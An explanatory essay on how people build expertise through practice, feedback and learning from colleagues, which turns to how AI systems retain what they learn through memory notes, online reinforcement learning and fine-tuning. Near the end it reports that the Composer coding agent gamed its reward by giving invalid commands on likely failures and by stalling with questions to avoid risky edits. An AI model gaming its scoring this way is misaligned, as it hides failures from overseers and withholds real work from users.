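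The figure for professions deserves the least weight. It rests on seven results from 321 programmers, military pilots, football referees and insurance salespeople. The correlation was 0.05, but a rough calculation from the reported significance level suggests the true value could be anywhere between about −0.15 and 0.25. The data therefore can't rule out an effect as large as the one in education, where the correlation was 0.21.

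Ericsson objected that many of the pooled studies had not measured deliberate practice. In *Given that the detailed original criteria for deliberate practice have not changed* (Ericsson, 2020), he argued that his critics had defined it too broadly and so included activities such as attending lectures and studying alone. The objection is reasonable for the education results, since a student in a lecture hall isn't repeatedly attempting a task and getting immediate feedback. It could also apply to some of the professions.

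The objection is much weaker for music. The Berlin study itself counted all solitary practice, apparently without asking whether a teacher had designed it. Macnamara and Maitra asked the Cleveland violinists about both solitary practice in general and practice designed by a teacher. Practice designed by a teacher explained 23% of the variance, slightly less than the 26% for all solitary practice, and the students rated it somewhat less relevant to improving. Macnamara and Maitra also point out that Ericsson's stricter definition led him to reject several of his own earlier studies.

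This evidence contradicts Ericsson's claim that practice largely accounts for differences between people, even in music, where the data are best. It is consistent with the claim that well-designed practice improves performance, which his critics accept. For most paid jobs, there is still very little evidence about how much deliberate practice people do or what they gain from it.

### Doctors and therapists

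There is more evidence on what happens when people simply accumulate years in a job. Ericsson argues in a handbook chapter that doing routine work proficiently may bring no further improvement. The teachers in Papay and Kraft's study kept improving after their fifth year, but doctors and psychotherapists seem to fit Ericsson's description better.

*Systematic Review* (Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai, 2005) collected 62 evaluations that compared doctors' knowledge or quality of care with their age or years in practice. In 32 of them, older or more experienced doctors did worse on every outcome measured, and in another 13 they did worse on some outcomes. Thirteen found no relationship. Two found that performance rose and then fell, and only two found that it improved with experience on some or all outcomes. In one of the evaluations, for example, doctors who had graduated more than 20 years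 earlier were less likely to follow standards for cancer screening.

This count shows the direction of the results but not the size of the differences. It also doesn't show that individual doctors get worse, because most such studies compare doctors of different ages at a single point in time, and those doctors learned different medicine when they trained. Suppose the recommended drug for a condition changed in 1990, and half of the doctors who had trained before then never switched. A survey in 2000 would find that older doctors prescribed the recommended drug less often, even though none of them had become worse at what they had learned.

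The measures may also favour recent graduates. Researchers can easily check whether a doctor ordered a recommended test, but checking whether the doctor noticed that a patient was frightened or that the usual diagnosis didn't fit is much harder. According to American Medical News (2005), the review acknowledges that judgement and humanism might improve with age. Years in practice are also a poor measure of how often a doctor has done a particular procedure. The heart surgeons in Huckman and Pisano's study had better results at hospitals where they had recently done more operations.

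Out-of-date knowledge is a problem for patients, whatever its cause. Robert Fletcher, one of the reviewers and a former internist, told American Medical News that older doctors are comfortable in their role and that patients like their confidence. Patients usually can't tell whether their treatment was the best available, so their gratitude gives the doctor no reason to look for a better one.

Research on psychotherapists avoids the problem of comparing generations. Goldberg, Rousmaniere and colleagues (2016), in *Do Psychotherapists Improve With Time and Experience?*, followed 170 therapists for an average of 4.7 years each, and one for nearly 18, tracking how much their 6,591 patients improved during treatment. On average, patients improved very slightly less as therapists gained experience. The decline was too small to matter much to any one patient, but most people would expect a gain.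 Germer, Weyrich and colleagues (2022), in *Does practice really make perfect?*, repeated the analysis and largely found no relationship between experience and outcome.

Therapists may have learned a good deal during training, before the data began. Experienced therapists might also get more difficult patients, although Goldberg and colleagues adjusted for several differences between patients and still found the decline. Fewer of the experienced therapists' patients left early. If those who stayed were harder to help, the average result could have fallen even as therapists got better at the important task of keeping patients in treatment. Therapists also varied, and some did improve.

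Another explanation is that therapists have little to learn from. In an article for the Society of Clinical Psychology, Goldberg notes that they don't necessarily get feedback that would let them assess their decisions. A patient who stops coming may have recovered, given up or found someone else, and one who gets better might have done so without therapy.

### When to trust experience

Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgement, while Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions quickly without comparing options. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009), they agree on two conditions for trusting a professional's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and the person must have had enough opportunity to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

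Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit met both conditions. They could detect dangerous infections in newborns before blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers asked them about specific incidents and identified the signs they had picked up. Some of these signs weren't yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of signs of infection in adults. The signs did indicate infection, the nurses had seen many sick babies, and later test results showed whether they had been right.

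People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Robin Hogarth calls settings where this happens "wicked", and Kahneman and Klein repeat his example of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to tell which patients would soon develop typhoid. He was infecting them by examining their tongues by hand without washing between patients, and each new case made him more confident. In what Hogarth calls a "kind" setting, feedback is accurate and arrives soon enough to correct mistakes.

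An environment can be regular even when individual outcomes are uncertain. A good poker player loses many hands, but the odds are stable, so better decisions win more over time. The 2014 review of practice fits this account. Deliberate practice explained 24% of the variance in performance in highly predictable activities such as running, 12% in moderately predictable ones such as fencing, and 4% in unpredictable ones such as handling an aircraft emergency.

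#### The anaesthetist

An anaesthetist works in a mostly kind setting. Drugs affect different patients in broadly similar ways, and if a dose is too high, the monitor may show falling blood pressure within minutes. The anaesthetist can correct the dose and see whether that works, several times a day for years.

The same person may have much less skill in other parts of the job. Kahneman and Klein believe this unevenness is normal in professional work. An anaesthetist may never hear about a patient who becomes confused three days after an operation. Severe allergic reactions during surgery provide immediate feedback, but an anaesthetist may see only a few in a career.

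#### The weather forecaster

A forecaster who gives a chance of rain for tomorrow finds out the next day whether it rained. Ten years of daily forecasts produce about 3,650 such results, none of which depend on the forecaster's confidence or the audience's opinion. Forecasters are less successful with hail than with routine temperature and rain, probably in part because hail is much rarer, which leaves them fewer cases to learn from.

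Kahneman and Klein also say that forecasters tend to recognise the limits of their expertise and will defer to colleagues who know local conditions better. Their frequent, public mistakes may be part of the reason.

#### The recruiter

A recruiter has to predict from perhaps an hour's conversation how someone will do in a job. The result takes months to appear and depends partly on the new employee's manager and colleagues. The recruiter also learns almost nothing about the people the firm turned down.

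Suppose 70% of applicants would do the job well. If a recruiter chose by tossing a coin, about 70% of the hires would succeed, and the recruiter could easily take that as evidence of good judgement. The recruiter would never find out that about 70% of the rejected applicants would have succeeded too. The setting becomes wicked if managers give the recruiter's favourites better projects, because the recruiter's prediction then helps cause their success.

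Kahneman had a similar experience in the Israeli army, where he assessed candidates for officer training. He felt that he knew each candidate well and could predict how they would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no value, but he still felt that he understood each new candidate. The psychologist James Shanteau's earlier list of occupations in which experienced people perform poorly also includes personnel selectors.

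Weak cues to good performance may still exist, and a simple formula can use them more consistently than a person can. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared human judgements with statistical ones. The statistical method did better in 63 studies, people did better in eight, and the two did about equally well in 65. A firm might therefore gain more by scoring every applicant on the same few questions than by finding a recruiter with ten more years of experience.

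#### The long-range political analyst

Long-range political forecasting meets neither condition. Someone who forecasts a region's politics ten years ahead waits a decade to find out whether the first forecast was right, and by then the leaders and alliances have changed. Philip Tetlock found that highly educated, experienced experts were no better at long-term political forecasts than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein think that large historical developments are too complex to predict this far ahead. If so, faster feedback wouldn't help, because there would be no stable pattern to learn.

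Analysts may still know a lot about a country and predict well what its government will do next month. Kahneman and Klein warn that success with such short-term questions can make people overconfident about long-term ones. A person's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether they have learned anything, and the kind of feedback they have had is a safer one.

### Adding practice to a job

Employers can help most where the environment is regular but the work provides too few attempts or too little feedback. An anaesthetist can practise handling several severe allergic reactions in an afternoon in a simulator, much as AI developers train models on simulated tasks before release. Fire drills also let people practise for a rare event. In a case review, the person who made a decision can learn an outcome they would otherwise never hear about, such as what happened to the confused patient after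 the operation.

Jeffrey Barsuk and colleagues at Northwestern University measured the results of simulator training in *Use of Simulation-Based Education to Reduce Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections* (2009). Junior doctors often have to insert a central venous catheter, a tube that runs into a large vein and can cause a dangerous infection. Ninety-two of them practised on a simulator with feedback and had to reach a set standard. In the intensive care unit where they then worked, infections fell from 3.2 to 0.5 per 1,000 days that patients had a catheter in place.

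That is a fall of about 84%. For 1,000 patients who each had a catheter for five days, it would mean between two and three infections instead of 16. The hospital did not choose at random who got the training, and these infections are rare, so chance could have affected the size of the fall. But the rate in another intensive care unit at the same hospital was 5.0 over the whole period, so a hospital-wide improvement is unlikely to explain the fall.

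Inserting a catheter is a short procedure with clear steps, so it suits a simulator well. Therapy is much less suited to one, but one agency tried to give its therapists more to learn from by tracking patients' progress, holding regular consultations about cases and encouraging deliberate practice. *Creating a Climate for Therapist Improvement* (Goldberg, Babins-Wagner and colleagues, 2016) covers 153 therapists and 5,128 patients at the agency over seven years. Patients' results improved by 0.035 standard deviations a year, and individual therapists improved over time.

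At that rate, it would take about seven years to move an average patient's result from the 50th percentile to the 60th. The researchers had no similar agency for comparison, so they couldn't tell how much of the gain came from the tracking, the consultations or the practice.

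## Apprenticeship and learning from colleagues

Case consultations like the therapists' are one way to learn from colleagues. Researchers have come closer to isolating the effect of this learning in other jobs, using two experiments and one large set of school records. In all three, people who worked with more skilled colleagues got better at their jobs, and the gains lasted after they stopped working together. It is much less clear whether AI tools are now reducing this kind of learning.

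### What an expert passes on

The philosopher Michael Polanyi, who made the idea of tacit knowledge famous, wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, an experienced surgeon can feel when a cut is heading into the wrong layer of tissue, but a student who has only read a description of that feeling probably wouldn't recognise it. To learn it, the student has to handle the tissue while someone who knows the feeling points it out.

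Students can't practise on patients unsupervised, so they need a way to take part before they are competent. In *Situated Learning* (1991), the anthropologist Jean Lave and the learning theorist Etienne Wenger argued that newcomers learn by doing real but low-risk tasks and gradually taking on ones more central to the group's work. Apprentice tailors in Liberia began by sewing on buttons and hemming cuffs, where mistakes can be redone, and learned last to cut cloth, where a mistake wastes the material. By the time they started cutting, they had also handled many finished garments and knew how the pieces fitted together.

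Working in the same building as experts isn't enough to learn from them. Lave and Wenger also describe apprentice butchers in supermarkets who spent their days wrapping meat where they couldn't see the skilled cutters at work.

Allan Collins, John Seely Brown and Susan Newman (1989) described six methods that experts use to teach apprentices, and applied them to school subjects under the name "cognitive apprenticeship". Suppose Priya is training to remove the prostate through an open incision. The hardest part is peeling away the nearby nerves without damaging them.

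The surgeon starts with **modelling**. He frees the nerves on one side while Priya assists, and explains that the right layers slide apart easily. In **coaching**, Priya does the work while he comments, perhaps telling her to pull less with her left hand. **Scaffolding** is support that lets her do part of a task before she can manage all of it. He holds the tissue taut so that she can see where the layers meet, and does the riskiest stretch himself. As she improves, he helps less.

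For **articulation**, he asks Priya to explain her reasoning. If she says she has stopped to avoid a blood vessel that is actually somewhere else, he has found a mistake he couldn't have seen by watching her hands. **Reflection** means comparing her work with an expert's, for instance by watching recordings of both. In **exploration**, she sets and solves problems herself. She might plan the next operation and decide how to deal with unusual anatomy, with him stepping in only if she asks or the patient is at risk.

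Priya could read some of the surgeon's explanations in a manual, but the manual's writer can't see what she is doing with her left hand. Collins, Brown and Newman based their list of six methods on examples of successful teaching. They didn't compare the methods in an experiment, so the list doesn't show which methods matter most.

### Sales agents who compared notes

*Workplace Knowledge Flows* (Sandvik, Saouma and colleagues, 2020) tested whether ordinary conversations between colleagues can raise performance at an American call centre that sold television, phone and internet services. The company assigned calls to agents at random, yet agents at the 75th percentile earned about 48% more revenue per call than those at the 25th.

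The researchers gave each of 653 agents a randomly chosen partner for four weeks in 2017. In one group, partners met to discuss their sales problems, and each wrote the other's advice on a worksheet. In another, partners received rewards for raising their joint revenue. A third group had both meetings and rewards. Agents in the control group had partners and saw their joint results displayed publicly, but nobody asked them to act on the results.

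| Group | Revenue per call during the four weeks | Sales 20 weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings | 24% higher | 18% to 21% higher |
| Rewards | 13% higher | No detectable difference |
| Meetings and rewards | Similar to meetings alone | 18% to 21% higher |

The rewards seem to have made agents try harder while there was something to win. If the meetings had worked only by motivating agents, their effect should have faded too.

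Agents did better with a partner whose earlier sales had been above the median, and weak sellers with strong partners gained most. If the worksheets had helped only by making agents think about their own calls, it wouldn't have mattered who their partner was. Differences in who quit didn't explain the results either. Strong sellers with weak partners sold about as much as before, so helping didn't noticeably hurt their sales.

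Some of the lasting gain may have come from continuing help, because managers believed that agents kept sharing advice after the experiment. The size of the effect is also uncertain, since the 24% comes from a working paper and the abstract of the published version of *Workplace Knowledge Flows* (2020) reports an average gain of more than 15%. The contrast between meetings and rewards appears in both versions.

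Adding rewards to the meetings made little difference, which suggests that strong sellers had already been willing to help and that their colleagues had been reluctant to ask. One agent said an "intimidation factor" had kept her from approaching colleagues, and the meetings gave her an excuse to talk to one of the company's best sellers. The company later added similar meetings to its training for new staff.

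### Teachers paired by strengths and weaknesses

Selling by phone is fairly simple to learn, so the result might not apply to a profession. In *Learning Job Skills from Colleagues at Work*, Papay, Taylor and colleagues (2016) ran a similar experiment with teachers at 14 schools in Tennessee. Evaluators there score every teacher on 19 skills, such as questioning and managing behaviour. At seven schools chosen at random, principals paired teachers who scored low on at least one skill with colleagues who were strong in many of the same skills. They asked the pairs to spend a year watching each other teach and working on those skills.

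Pupils of the weaker teachers scored 0.12 standard deviations higher than pupils of similar teachers at the other schools, and the version published in 2020 reports the same figure. That would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to almost the 55th. The effect is larger than the 0.08 standard deviations that Papay and Kraft found mathematics teachers gain from their first five years in the job. Only 61% of the weaker teachers took part in that role, so the effect on those who did may have been closer to 0.20.

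Papay and colleagues then looked for evidence of what caused the improvement. If teachers were learning skills from their partners, they should have improved most where the partner was strong, and they did. Their evaluation scores rose by 0.27 standard deviations in skills where they were weak and their partner was strong, and much less, if at all, in their other weak skills. Pupils' gains were also concentrated in the classes of teachers with well-matched partners.

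There was no sign that larger gaps between partners produced larger gains, as they should have if embarrassment or competition had made the weaker teachers work harder. Pairs who taught the same subject or year group did not clearly do better either, as they might have if the benefit came from sharing lesson plans, but this test was imprecise. Principals did many of the evaluations and knew about the programme, but favouritism would have produced this pattern only if they had inflated scores on the matched skills in particular.

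A year later, the estimated effect on pupils had grown to 0.25. This figure is shaky because it only just approached statistical significance and 40 of the 136 teachers had dropped out of the data. But it makes it unlikely that the gains vanished when the year ended.

Participants in both experiments were told to work together. Jackson and Bruegmann (2009), in *Teaching Students and Teaching Each Other*, used North Carolina primary school records to see whether colleagues teach each other without being told to. They followed teachers who stayed at one school while colleagues in the same year group came and went. They measured each colleague's effectiveness from pupils' results in earlier years, so the teacher being studied couldn't have influenced it.

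When the average effectiveness of a teacher's colleagues rose by one standard deviation, the teacher's own pupils scored about 0.04 standard deviations higher in mathematics and 0.03 higher in reading. These pupils had one teacher all year, so the better colleagues hadn't taught them.

The effect also persisted. In mathematics, the previous year's colleagues mattered about as much as the current ones. Jackson told Education Week (2009) that a teacher who had worked harder only because of an impressive colleague should have stopped when that colleague was no longer there. The effects of three years with better colleagues add up to about 0.08 in mathematics and 0.07 in reading.

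These teachers weren't assigned to schools or year groups at random, so schools may have given some year groups both better teachers and better pupils. Jackson and Bruegmann checked for this by testing whether next year's colleagues predicted this year's scores, since teachers couldn't yet have learned from colleagues they would only join the following year. They found no significant relationship. But they couldn't tell whether teachers learned directly from their colleagues or whether having good colleagues prompted them to study on their own.

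They also estimate that about a fifth of the difference between teachers comes from their colleagues over the previous two years. This estimate is less reliable because it compares results from two samples, one of which was much smaller since it required two earlier years of records.

### Whether it matters most early in a career

First-year teachers responded most to better colleagues in Jackson and Bruegmann's data, although the difference was clear only in mathematics. Surveys show a similar pattern across many jobs. *How do Workers Learn?* (Ma, Nakab and Vidart, 2026) finds that workers in Germany and the United States learn less from colleagues as they gain experience, while training from outside the firm becomes more common until mid-career and then declines. In an earlier version of the paper, 31% of German workers said they had learned skills for their current tasks from co-workers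 or superiors. The figure for Americans was 23%, but they were asked a narrower question about jobs such as internships and apprenticeships.

Ma and colleagues' suggested explanation is that almost everyone around a new worker knows more than they do, but the number of such people shrinks as the worker improves. In their economic model, people learn only from those who are more skilled. Removing learning from colleagues lowers workers' average skill in the model by 11%, and removing outside training lowers it by 7%. These figures come from a simulated economy, so they depend on the model's assumptions.

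A single scale doesn't describe the Tennessee teachers' skills well. A teacher could be good at planning lessons but bad at managing behaviour, and so have something to learn from a colleague who was no better overall. Teachers with more than ten years' experience gained at least as much from their partner as the others did, although the study was too small to compare the groups precisely. Experienced workers may learn less from colleagues partly because nobody has matched them with someone who is strong where they are weak.

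### Trainees the robot made optional

Surgeons teach trainees partly because they need their help. Open surgery usually takes four hands, so the trainee has to be at the operating table. A surgeon using a robot controls all of its arms alone from a console, and so has less need of a trainee.

For *Shadow Learning* (2018), Matt Beane spent two years observing open and robotic surgery at five sites, and interviewed people about surgical training at 13 other leading American hospitals. Trainees in open surgery learned well by gradually doing more of the operation, but in robotic surgery they mostly watched. Beane said in UC Santa Barbara's *Shining a Light on Shadow Learning* (2020) that trainees in robotic surgery got "ten to twenty times less practice".

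The surgeons had understandable reasons, since a trainee is slower and makes more mistakes. *Learning to Work With Intelligent Machines* (Beane, 2020) describes a senior trainee who would be lucky to operate for more than 15 minutes of a four-hour procedure. If she made a mistake, the surgeon could tap a screen to take back control in front of the whole team. In such a hospital, Priya would still get hours of modelling but very little coaching.

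Only a minority of trainees became competent, and they did it by bending the rules. Some specialised in robotics early, at the expense of their general training. Some practised on simulators and studied videos of operations when they were supposed to be learning in other ways. Others found chances to operate with little supervision, for instance by moving to departments where the senior surgeons knew less about the robot and were more willing to let them operate. Beane found that this produced overly narrow specialists and too few experts to meet demand.

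Fieldwork like this is good for showing how trainees lose practice, but not for showing how many hospitals have the problem or whether patients did worse. Hospitals may also have changed their training since. Trainees outside surgery have lost practice for the same reason. Beane describes Callen Anthony's research at an investment bank that used software to help value companies. Junior analysts pulled reports from the software and passed them to senior partners, who did the analysis without them.

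One group at the bank ignored this arrangement and did the analysis together. They worked more slowly and made some mistakes that were hard to catch, but the juniors learned the whole process. They also discovered that valuations of the same company from different software packages sometimes differed by billions of dollars.

### AI tools and junior workers

AI tools could have the same effect on many more jobs, because the tasks they do easily are often the ones newcomers start with. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed.

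Some experiments suggest that people learn less when AI helps them. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) reviews a trial by Shen and Tamkin in which 52 software developers learned to use an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant scored about 50% on a later quiz, compared with 67% for those without one. The developers with AI weren't significantly faster either, according to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026). Those who delegated the work to the AI scored lowest, but they had chosen to work that way, so they may already have differed from the rest.

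Other experiments found benefits. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, asked undergraduates to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with or without AI. Students with AI scored higher on a test taken without it immediately afterwards, and kept a smaller advantage a week later. The gains lasted for students who used AI as a tutor but faded for those who had it write for them. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), another randomised experiment, found that some of the improvement people showed with AI carried over to questions they answered without it, and found no sign of harm. Those questions came straight after the task and concerned the same problem, so they provide little evidence about lasting skill.

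These results conflict less if the effect on learning depends on which part of the work the AI takes over. Contractor and Reyes found that students with AI spent less time writing and more time reading and looking for information, which probably helped on a test about the topic. A developer who lets AI write the code misses practice in the skills the quiz tested. The tool's design can matter too. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes an experiment in which school pupils did worse in mathematics after unrestricted use of AI, while an AI tutor designed to support their learning largely avoided the harm.

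None of these experiments followed junior workers through months in a job. The customer support agents in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study come closest, and they kept part of their improvement when the AI assistant failed. An observational study of colonoscopies is less encouraging. According to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies before AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. That study is about losing existing skill, and other changes at the hospitals could explain some of the drop.

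AI could also change how much help juniors get from colleagues. *Mentorship, Interrupted* (Xing, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines Google Summer of Code, a programme that pays newcomers to work on open-source software with a mentor. It draws on the mentors' mailing list and interviews with 15 mentors and organisers. Mentors said they now spent more of their time checking whether newcomers understood the code they submitted. One estimated that reviews took 20% to 30% longer when a newcomer disclosed using AI, and one organisation left the programme because it couldn't cope with the extra work.

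Another mentor asked contributors why they had made a change and received an AI-generated answer. Articulation fails in this case because the mentor learns nothing about the contributor's reasoning. But some mentors thought AI helped newcomers ask better questions, and one used it to prepare introductory material. Mentors could also check and teach in the same conversation by asking contributors to explain their code. Xing and colleagues didn't interview the newcomers, who might describe this differently.

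Interviews with software developers elsewhere are similarly mixed. In *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026), senior developers in South Korea said that AI had taken over the entry-level tasks that once helped juniors develop. One credited his own progress partly to years of "grunt work". The researchers add that companies had never done much to protect this route to seniority. Interns and junior developers in *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) gave AI much of their routine coding and testing but kept decisions about business rules and the overall design for themselves.

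In *From Junior to Senior* (2026), a junior engineer recalled that a mentor had told them to take any further questions to ChatGPT. Other engineers were glad to be able to ask AI instead. One had been criticised for bothering senior colleagues too often, and another used AI to learn the finance that the job required. If the fear of looking ignorant stops people from asking questions, as it seems to have done at the call centre, a tool they don't mind asking could help them learn. But a senior colleague might then never hear the question that would have revealed a deeper misunderstanding.

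A person who never gets a junior job can't learn from it, and researchers disagree about whether AI is reducing junior hiring. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) cites studies that found falling employment or hiring among young people in the occupations most exposed to AI in the United States and Sweden. In some settings, the apparent effect is much weaker after accounting for remote work. Other studies found no distinct fall in junior hiring since language models appeared, or no rise in unemployment. One found that job advertisements fell in exposed occupations, but not significantly more for juniors than for seniors.

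### Inexpressible or only unwritten

When newcomers have less contact with experts, how much they lose depends partly on whether the experts could write down what they know. Often they could, but nobody has asked them to. Between 72% and 82% of the call-centre worksheets contained specific advice, such as how to pitch a bundle of products or handle a failed credit check. The others contained only encouragement, such as "be confident". Agents whose worksheets recorded specific advice had the largest lasting gains.

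This suggests that the best sellers could put a good part of their advantage into words. A worksheet contains only what someone managed to say, so it can't show how much they left out. The Tennessee teachers both talked and watched each other teach, so their results don't show whether the talking or the watching helped.

Experts may also leave something out because they don't realise it matters. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied physicists who were trying to build a new kind of laser. He found that nobody had succeeded using published articles alone, and those who did succeed had been in contact with someone whose laser already worked. One important detail was that certain wires had to be short. Some physicists got this right by accident because they had copied a working design. Once physicists understood that the length mattered, they could write it down.

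People sometimes need careful questions about specific cases before they can put such knowledge into words, as the neonatal nurses did. The wholesaler's clerk might be unable to say in general which late payers need a phone call. But the clerk may remember, when asked about one customer, that the owner always pays late in August and never needs chasing. Recordings of experts at work could also capture patterns that the experts have never noticed.

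Some knowledge is of little use to a learner even when it is put into words. Polanyi gave a formula for how sharply a cyclist must steer to avoid falling, based on speed and the angle of lean, and pointed out that knowing it doesn't enable anyone to ride. A cyclist has no time to calculate this, although an engineer could build the formula into a machine that balances a bicycle. Similarly, Priya can learn in a minute that the right layers of tissue slide apart easily in surgery, but she may need dozens of operations to recognise the feeling in time to stop cutting.

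## How AI systems can keep what they learn while working

Dozens of operations would gradually change what Priya can feel with her hands. An AI model could handle dozens of similar cases in a day, but it would keep what it learned only if someone arranged to store it. Notes are quick to write and easy to correct, but the model has to reread them in every session. Further training can make a lesson permanent, but it usually takes much more data and can damage skills the model already has.

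### Keeping the whole record

If the wholesaler kept one session with the model open indefinitely, that session would contain every invoice the model had sent and every reply. Current models can use very long records. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on a test of finding specific items in half a million to a million tokens of text, compared with 73.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

The main obstacle is computer memory. A model stores intermediate results for every token it has read so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for each new word. Patel's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* gives the example of Llama 3 70B, an open model that stores 320 kilobytes per token, or about 320 gigabytes for a single session of a million tokens. Its weights hold an average of 0.075 bits per token of training text, about 35 million times less than it stores for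 each token in a session. Newer designs need less memory, but a year of office work produces a lot of text, and an hour of video alone takes about a million tokens.

A clerk's memory is more like the weights in this respect. After a year, the clerk has forgotten the wording of nearly every email but knows that Marlow is fussy about paperwork. Patel argues that losing detail helps people generalise. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) believe that language models, unlike people, do better with long, detailed material from which they can pick out what matters. If so, the main reason to shorten a model's record is cost.

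### Summaries, searches and notes

Compaction shortens the record all at once, based on the model's prediction of what will matter later, which can be very wrong. Zhang and colleagues describe a system that rewrote its notes after each task on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday jobs in simulated apps such as email. At one point the notes were 18,282 tokens long and the system's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the same model scored with no notes.

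A model that can search the original text, as GPT-6 Astra can in Codex, is partly protected against this, like a clerk who can look up an old email. But the model has no reason to search for Marlow's special rule unless something hints that the rule exists, just as Nadia couldn't ask about insurance rules she had never heard of.

Notes that last for months can also go out of date. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, ChatGPT's first memory feature, from 2024, mostly saved things when a user gave a strong cue, such as asking it to remember a trip, and these notes often became wrong over time. In newer versions, a background process uses past conversations to rewrite the notes, so that "You're going to Singapore in July" later becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026". Users can also read and correct a summary of these memories, which they can't do with a colleague's memory.

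Anthropic offers a similar process for AI agents, also called dreaming. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), the process reviews the sessions of several agents and looks for recurring mistakes, methods the agents have converged on, and preferences shared by a team. It then edits the agents' notes, either automatically or after a person approves the changes. The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn* adds that the process can read up to 100 past sessions and leaves the original notes intact, so a company could go back to them after a bad edit. Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, saw completion rates rise about sixfold in its tests, but Anthropic doesn't give the starting rate.

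Zhang and colleagues' own method builds a playbook of separate entries so that no single rewrite can destroy it. The same model, in three separate roles, attempts a task, reviews the attempt for lessons, and turns those lessons into short entries. An ordinary program then adds them to the playbook without changing the existing entries, and occasionally removes near-duplicates. Each entry includes counts of how often it has helped the model and how often it has misled it. An entry about Marlow's subject lines might have helped 14 times and misled the model twice, both in the past week, which would suggest that Marlow has changed its rule.

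The method raised scores on agent tasks by an average of 10.6% over competing methods, and it could work without anyone supplying correct answers. For instance, the model could learn from whether its code ran.

A playbook resembles a firm's manual more than a worker's memory. Any copy of the model can use a new entry immediately, much as the second crew at the car plant benefited from problems the first crew had solved. However, a clerk eventually stops needing the manual, while the model has to reread the playbook every session, though it reads very fast. Patel also doubts that notes can pass on new skills at all.

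### Learning from millions of users

Developers can instead use experience from real work to change the weights. The coding tool Cursor does this with Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. The programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key or rejects it by carrying on. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, explains how Cursor uses these choices to train the model.

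In a simplified version of their method, the model earns 0.75 points for an accepted suggestion, loses 0.25 for a rejected one, and gets nothing if it stays silent. If a programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Making a suggestion therefore raises the model's expected reward only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. This kind of reinforcement learning needs data from the current version of the model, so Cursor releases an update, collects reactions to it, and trains again. Each round takes one and a half to two hours, during which Tab handles at least 25 million of its more than 400 million daily requests.

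The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions per request therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so Tab had mostly learned to withhold suggestions that programmers would have rejected.

This is like a worker learning from repetition and visible results, but on a scale no worker could match. The feedback is much less informative than what most workers get. A rejection doesn't show what was wrong, and a programmer may accept a suggestion that contains a bug, just as Nadia's customers never complained about overpayments.

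Cursor uses a similar method for Composer, an agent that carries out longer coding tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they can release a new version every five hours. Training on billions of tokens of experience produced small gains. In a comparison test with users, Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

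Composer also learned to exploit the scoring. At first, Cursor discarded any example in which Composer gave an invalid command, so Composer began giving invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it lost no points for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed both problems and changed the scoring. An employee might avoid blame in the same way, but a bad habit in Composer's weights immediately affects everyone who uses it.

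Pooling works because millions of people are teaching the model roughly the same thing. Marlow's rule would be averaged out, and if the model did learn it, it would be wrong for other customers. Patel wrote in June 2026 that no model had yet learned different things for different users in this way. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, and in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, the start-up Engram describes its own models as "always training".

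### Why training can erase older skills

The wholesaler could train a model only on its own records, but this would cause catastrophic forgetting. A model with only two weights is enough to show why.

Suppose the model predicts how many days a customer will take to pay. It adds one number if the customer is large and another if the customer is abroad. Both numbers are 30, so it correctly predicts that large foreign customers pay after 60 days. The wholesaler then trains it on new records from large domestic customers, who pay after 50 days. Training raises the first number from 30 to 50 and leaves the second at 30, because none of the new customers is abroad. The model's predictions are now right for large domestic customers, but it predicts 80 days instead of 60 for large foreign ones.

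The numbers 50 and 10 would have been right for both groups, but the new records contain no evidence for them. Including some old records would have supplied it. Mixing in old data is harder with a language model, because its older skills came from an enormous body of text that the wholesaler doesn't have.

Language models can lose much of their earlier knowledge when they learn something new. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) taught a model new facts and then retested it on general-knowledge questions. Its score fell by 89% when they trained all of its weights, and by 71% when they used LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights.

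Their own method reduced the loss to 11% while the model learned just as much. They used a model with a large bank of memory slots and changed only the slots that a new fact activated much more strongly than ordinary text did. In the two-weight example, this would be like giving large domestic customers their own number. A follow-up, *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026), added such slots to existing models and again found little forgetting, whereas training all the weights badly damaged the models' mathematical reasoning.

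### Turning one correction into training

Self-distillation deals with forgetting differently, by using the model's ability to learn in context. A model often does a task better after reading a correction, and self-distillation trains it to behave as if it had read the correction even when the correction isn't there.

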